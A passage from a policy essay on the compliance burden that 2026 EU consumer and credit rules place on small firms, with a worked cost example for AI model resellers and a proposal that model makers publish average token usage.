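Small companies have already objected to the new EU rules. In EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), SMEunited, which represents small firms, complains of overlapping duties and legal uncertainty. Austria's retail association reports in Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026) that the credit directive burdens smaller shops mainly with checks and paperwork, and larger ones with expensive system changes. It warns that some shops could restrict their pay-later offers if the work and cost are too great. Both groups argue for their members, but their basic point is sound because a fixed cost is a greater burden for a firm with fewer customers.

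Suppose a reseller offers 12 models at three effort settings and has to run 300 test tasks on each combination every year. If every task cost as much as one on GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, the tests would cost about $35,000 a year. A reseller with 500 customers paying $240 a year would spend 29 percent of its revenue on the tests, while a seller with a million customers would spend less than 4 cents per customer.

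Exempting small sellers altogether would repeat the flaw in the state lending laws, since buyers could not compare an exempt seller with the others. Reducing the work for small sellers would be better. If each model maker had to publish the average quantities its models use on the standard tasks, a reseller that left the models unchanged could multiply those quantities by its own prices on a spreadsheet. A reseller that added its own software would have to test the result, because extra instructions and steps change the number of tokens, but it could limit the expense by testing only its default setting.
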